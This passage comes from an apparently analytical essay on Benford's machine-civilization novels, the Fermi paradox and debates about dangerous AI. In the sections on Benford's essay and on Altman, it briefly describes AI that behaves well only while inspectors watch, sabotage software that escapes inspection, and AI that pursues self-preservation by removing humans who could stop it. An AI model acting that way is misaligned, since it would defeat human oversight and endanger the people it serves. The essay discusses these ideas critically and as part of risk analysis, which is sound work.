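Machines might also ignore biological life. Ćirković describes a family of proposals in which advanced civilizations become something we wouldn't recognize, with interests we can't imagine. In one version they turn inward, toward ever denser computing, and have no use for other civilizations' planets. Benford's mechs on Snowglade show some of this indifference, since they mostly treat humans as vermin.

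Indifference explains why no machine civilization has contacted or attacked us, but not why we can't see one. A civilization that didn't care about humans would have no reason to hide from them, and if it used enough energy, its waste heat would be detectable. Ivliev cites a search of infrared data that found no obvious cases of galaxies whose civilizations were capturing much of their starlight. Machines that ignored life but took raw materials might also have dismantled the solar system by now.

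Indifferent machines could explain why we see no aliens only if they stayed at home or kept their activities small. In a 2026 article that Ivliev discusses, Sergey Popov argues that they would stay at home. In his view, civilizations hand more of their decisions to AI as they grow more complicated, and a rational AI would have no reason to build a galactic empire if the main motives for one are prestige and romance.

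Ivliev agrees about the empire but thinks a rational AI would still want backups, because a civilization that lives around one star can lose everything in one catastrophe. By his estimate, sending a ten-kilogram probe off at 1% of the speed of light takes only about 12.5 gigawatt-hours, which a solar collector one kilometer square could gather in less than half a day. Some civilizations might still choose not to send probes, but Ivliev finds it hard to believe that all of them would, as the silence would require. He expects small, quiet machines carrying archives and perhaps genomes, with strict limits on how far they copy themselves.

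This picture is much friendlier than Benford's, but Ivliev draws a bleak conclusion from it. If even cautious civilizations would send probes, and we have found none, then probably no old, stable civilization with self-sustaining machine industry ever arose close enough to reach us. AI makes the Fermi paradox harder to resolve because it removes most of the reasons a civilization might have for not sending probes.

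The simplest explanation may be that we are alone, or nearly alone, in the observable universe. Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argue, in work that Ivliev also summarizes, that this is quite plausible because we know so little about how often life and intelligence arise. The berserker hypothesis can't be ruled out on present evidence, but it has to assume that machines police the whole galaxy, when the absence of other civilizations could explain the silence without them.

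Researchers could check some of this by looking for small, dead artifacts. Ivliev recommends searching the Moon, asteroids and stable orbits around the solar system, and mentions an earlier suggestion to search images from lunar spacecraft. Walmsley finds his two derelicts in much the same places, although Ivliev doesn't expect anything as big as Icarus.

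## How is the novel used in discussions of dangerous AI?

Hardly anyone uses the novel in discussions of dangerous AI. Writers on AI and on transhumanism, the movement to extend human abilities through technology, occasionally mention Benford, but they usually mean his later novels or a different book. The most serious citation is still in Brin's 1983 article, which is about aliens. No well-known argument about dangerous AI seems to depend on *In the Ocean of Night*.

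### Who mentions Benford?

The clearest mention of the mechs comes from Anders Sandberg, years before he co-wrote the poster on hostile probes. In February 1997 he posted to the Extropians mailing list, a transhumanist forum, in a thread about "universal Schelling points", places where strangers who can't communicate might each expect to find the other. He had praised Greg Bear's description of the galactic center, and then explained that he meant Gregory Benford.

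In a 1997 post, Sandberg describes the mechs as "a metacivilization of robots and AI". They compete with organic beings and with creatures made of electromagnetic fields, and he thinks they are all there for the enormous energy around the central black hole. He recommends the last four novels, "especially for the beautiful descriptions of the odd alien life and physics". He mentions the earlier books only in passing, as "apparently two or three" that take place 30,000 years before the rest, so he probably hadn't read the 1977 novel. He is making a point about where aliens might gather and doesn't warn about AI.

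Sandberg didn't press the recommendation. In a February 1998 post he suggested fiction about posthumans, and in another that August he listed authors worth reading "from a transhumanist point of view". Both posts name Greg Egan, Vernor Vinge and Linda Nagata but not Benford, who is also missing from the reading list on Sandberg's Transhuman Page. That list includes Charles Stross's *Scratch Monkey*, in which artificial intelligences rule a network built by self-replicating probes, so Sandberg clearly didn't object to the subject.

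Other sources that mention Benford cite different works. A transhumanist book list at Nanotechnology Now includes *Chiller*, a thriller about freezing the dead that he published under the name Sterling Blake. The historian Michael Bess lists Benford's nonfiction book on robots in his *Alphabetical Bibliography*. Centauri Dreams' *Science Fiction and the Probe* mentions his story "Dark Sanctuary". It also describes Carl Sagan and William Newman's argument that no one would build self-replicating probes because, like viruses, they would endanger their makers and every species they met. The article doesn't use Benford's mechs as an example, though they would have illustrated this danger well.

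LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum host much of the argument about AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humans. Neither seems to have a well-known post that uses Benford's machines. In a LessWrong post on a closely related subject, Craig Walton, who studies the origins of life at ETH Zurich and Cambridge, asks why we don't see the machines that other civilizations should have built. He doesn't cite Benford. The post probably dates from 2025 or later, since he made some of its images with Grok 3.

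The economist Naudé (2023) comes closest to describing the Snark's galaxy. In *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that if AI is likely to overtake its makers on Earth, it has probably done so elsewhere, and that any advanced civilization we meet will therefore be an AI. He says his hypotheses rest on scientific speculation, "not science fiction", but he takes one of his two main arguments from Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest*, in which civilizations hide and attack any others they find.

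Benford's mechs also compete with Saberhagen's berserkers as an example of dangerous AI, and they take several novels to explain, whereas the word "berserker" is easy to understand on its own. Centauri Dreams cites *Terminator* and the berserkers as examples of an advanced AI that finds human demands for energy and resources a nuisance, and Hanson uses Saberhagen's word in *On Berserkers*. Boucher and McAvan (2026) report in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman, who run AI companies, all name Iain M. Banks, whose novels are about a utopia.

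### What does Benford think of real AI?

Benford was not worried about dangerous AI when he wrote *Fear Not The AI* (2015). In it, he calls Frankenstein an enduring but misleading icon and puts the chance that a self-driving car will suddenly decide to kill its passenger at zero, "if you're smart in designing it".

His first reason is that fear protects us, because people will inspect any AI that can act in the physical world, test it in the field and limit its use at first. He admits that sabotage software is harder to watch. It could spread over many networks and evolve, and some of it might escape inspection. But he expects defensive software to evolve faster, because its designers can select improvements on purpose while the sabotage software depends partly on random mutation.

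This isn't very convincing, since Benford also says that most sabotage software would come from bad actors. Bad actors can select improvements on purpose too. Inspection also works best when the inspectors can recognize a failure. Anyone can tell that a car has crashed, but checking the work of an AI is much harder if it knows more than its inspectors or behaves well only while they are watching.

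His second reason is that humans are "damned hard to kill". We survived predators, climate shocks and rival hominids, and he thinks our love of ball games is left over from hunting small animals. An AI that tried to take over would have to fight us, an angry and agile species, on our own ground, the material world.

*Great Sky River* is a good argument against this. The Bishops are agile and angry, they know Snowglade well, and the mechs have almost wiped them out anyway. Niven wrote in *Reason* of the previous novel, *Across the Sea of Suns*, that "in the wide sense the machines are unbeatable", though he added that life is unbeatable too. Benford could reply that the Bishops survive and that his saga ends with humans carrying a weapon that can kill mechs, but the Bishops survive as scavengers on a ruined planet, which is little reassurance.

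Benford's one real worry was that people would lose confidence in themselves once AI outperformed them at the highest levels. He thought this was distant and might never happen. AI still had trouble with the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation, and he saw no sign of originality in it. He expected the answer to be clearer in "a decade or two".

A decade later, AI can pass the Turing test and produce original mathematics, so the one danger Benford took seriously is no longer distant. His other two reasons, careful inspection and humans' talent for hunting, are also less reassuring when the machine may be cleverer than the people. This might not have changed his mood, though. He wrote of an AI with real originality, "I will not fear it—I have some good questions to ask it," which is roughly how Walmsley approaches the Snark.

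Benford had already written about robots at length with the biologist Elisabeth Malartre in *Beyond Human* (2007). According to the publisher's description, robots will fight fires and perform surgery, and after a decade or two they will be as unremarkable as computer screens. Another description raises the question of what such creatures will think about us, which has a much darker answer in the novels.

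*Beyond Human* concludes that consciousness and intellect emerge from the complexity of the brain and can't be reduced to the working of its parts, according to a copy of the Publishers Weekly review at Apple Books. If minds do come from complexity, a sufficiently complex machine might have one too, which would count against the Snark's claim that machines can't enter the "universe of essences".

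### Would Benford's machines count as an AI takeover?

Most of the novel's machine civilizations would not count as dangerous AI, at least as people now use the term. In the Snark's account, the makers kill themselves, so their machines don't have to overthrow anyone. These civilizations would have died even if they had never built the machines, so the story gives the Snark's listeners a reason to fear their own wars but no particular reason to fear AI.

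In current arguments about dangerous AI, the makers are still alive when they lose control. Walton describes the literature on misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with ours) as concerned with superintelligent machines that take over or replace society. He also doubts that an AI aggressive enough to destroy its creators would then stay quietly at home. Metro Silicon Valley's *AI Risks, Jobs and the Future of Humanity* quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who thinks it conceivable that "humanity is just a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence". The Snark could have said the same, but Hinton also warns of AI systems "taking control", which is not part of the Snark's story.

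In other scenarios, AI helps a civilization destroy itself. Centauri Dreams suggests that civilizations may turn AI into weapons and that the resulting incidents could escalate to thermonuclear war. Earth's war in *Across the Sea of Suns* is somewhat similar, except that humans did not build the machines that provoke it.

The mechs see organic species as rivals, but their treatment of humans on Snowglade also resembles a newer idea of dangerous AI. Many modern writers expect AI to kill people as a side effect of pursuing another goal. Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, explained this idea in *Machine intelligence, part 1*, a blog post from the same year as Benford's essay. He wrote that we wish bacteria no harm when we wash our hands, but we don't want them to get in the way of our plans. The mechs dried out Snowglade to suit themselves, and most of them pay little attention to the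 people still on it.

The Watchers are different, since they guard worlds that the machines don't otherwise want, but Altman's argument can cover them too. He adds that an AI with the goal of self-preservation could benefit from there being no humans, and that survival is likely to be a useful step toward many other goals. A machine could therefore treat a species as a rival without hating it, because that species might one day stop it from pursuing its goals. This makes the rivalry in Benford's novel more similar to the side effects Altman describes than it first appears.

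The novelist Toby Weston, in *Hatred Is Still Attention* (2026), thinks stories about hostile machines flatter us, because if machines bother to exterminate humans, then humans are still "important enough to require a policy". He thinks a stranger possibility, and one storytellers are more likely to ignore, is that machines might be broadly benign and then become absorbed in their own discoveries and wars. By his standard, the million-year guard over Isis implies that its inhabitants matter a great deal. The mech cities of Snowglade, which mostly fight each other, are closer to the possibility he describes, though they are not benign.

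The biggest difference between Benford's machines and the AI in current debates is their origin. Humans didn't build the Snark or the mechs and have no chance to redesign them, so the novels offer little guidance on how to make an AI safe. Current arguments are mostly about systems that companies train and choose to release. The historian Jill Lepore, in an August 2026 interview with Brianne Kane, says stories about robot overlords leave out how the robots got so much power and who gave it to them. Benford leaves this out too, and anyone who could have explained it is long dead by the time his machines appear.

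Naudé tries to connect the two dangers. Even if we learned to give our own AI the right goals, he argues, an alien AI could still destroy us. He supports this with a simple game:

1. Earth chooses whether to broadcast or keep silent.
2. If Earth broadcasts, an alien civilization hears it and can reply, keep silent or strike.
3. A strike costs Earth everything and gives the aliens a small gain, because Earth can never threaten them. Every other outcome is worth zero to both sides.

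In Naudé's game, the aliens do best by striking, so Earth should keep silent. This result follows directly from the payoffs, which assign no penalty to a strike and no value to conversation. Naudé mentions that a real strike might reveal the attacker's position, but the payoffs leave out that risk. The Snark would also assign different payoffs, because it travels to collect information and dead civilizations provide little of it. In Benford's novel, NASA strikes first and the machine leaves.

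Naudé advises speeding up AI development, since we may need advanced AI to detect and resist an alien one. His own figures make this look unwise. He cites a 50% chance of superintelligence on Earth by 2050, and an estimate of about 500 million years before we meet an expanding alien civilization. A hidden attacker could arrive sooner, but it makes little sense to hasten a danger that may be decades away to prepare for one that may never come.

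Walton thinks humans may be the first species in the galaxy to get this far. If so, the galaxy's silence doesn't show that AI always kills its makers. He calls work on alignment "an absolute priority" because the outcome is still open.

### Could machine successors be good news?

Some people would be happy for machines to inherit the Earth. The best known is Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University who wrote *Mind Children* (1988). Brad Leithauser explains in *No Loyalty to DNA*, a 1989 review for *The New Yorker*, that Moravec expects new forms of life to "mature into entities as complex as ourselves". The publisher's description, on the book's LibraryThing page, says that Moravec is inviting readers to imagine a "wonderful postbiological future" in which human minds might take part, not warning them of a takeover.

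In Charles Platt's profile of him, Moravec complains that our brains need years of unnatural training to do science and begin to deteriorate soon after we have learned how. He expects robots to displace us as the dominant form of life but thinks they will love us. He also asks whether anyone really wants thousands more years of the "same old human soap opera".

This argument has some merit. People already accept that their children will replace them and have different ideas, and a machine that carried on human science might be a better heir than none. But children don't usually kill their parents to replace them. Moravec's plan also depends on the robots' affection for humans, which is a big assumption. In his 1993 essay *The Age of Robots*, he described the coming general-purpose robots as "literal-minded slaves" and expected them to be mass-produced in about a decade, which was far too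 early.

Even if our machine heirs loved us, their descendants might not once they had spread across the galaxy. Walton argues that a machine civilization that large couldn't keep all its copies identical, because messages travel no faster than light and each copy has to adapt to local materials and energy. Copies would vary, some would spread better than others, and natural selection would produce a family tree of machines. One commenter on his post doubts that evolution favors expansion into space at all, since no creature has ever gained anything by flying to the stars.

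Benford's galaxy looks like the result of this process. Its Snark, Watchers and Mantis don't behave like products of a single design. Of the three, the Snark is the one Moravec would probably be pleased to claim, because it is patient and curious and doesn't shoot back. It still does harm when it takes over Alexandria's body without asking anyone, though it does this to look around.

The Snark is weak support for Moravec's view, however. He thinks that machines will surpass human minds, but the Snark has outlived organic civilizations and still believes that they had something it can never have. Moravec also hopes that humans will take part in the machines' future, while the Snark's makers have no part in its future. The closest thing in the series to his idea is on the human side of the war, where the Bishops carry recordings of their dead in their heads.
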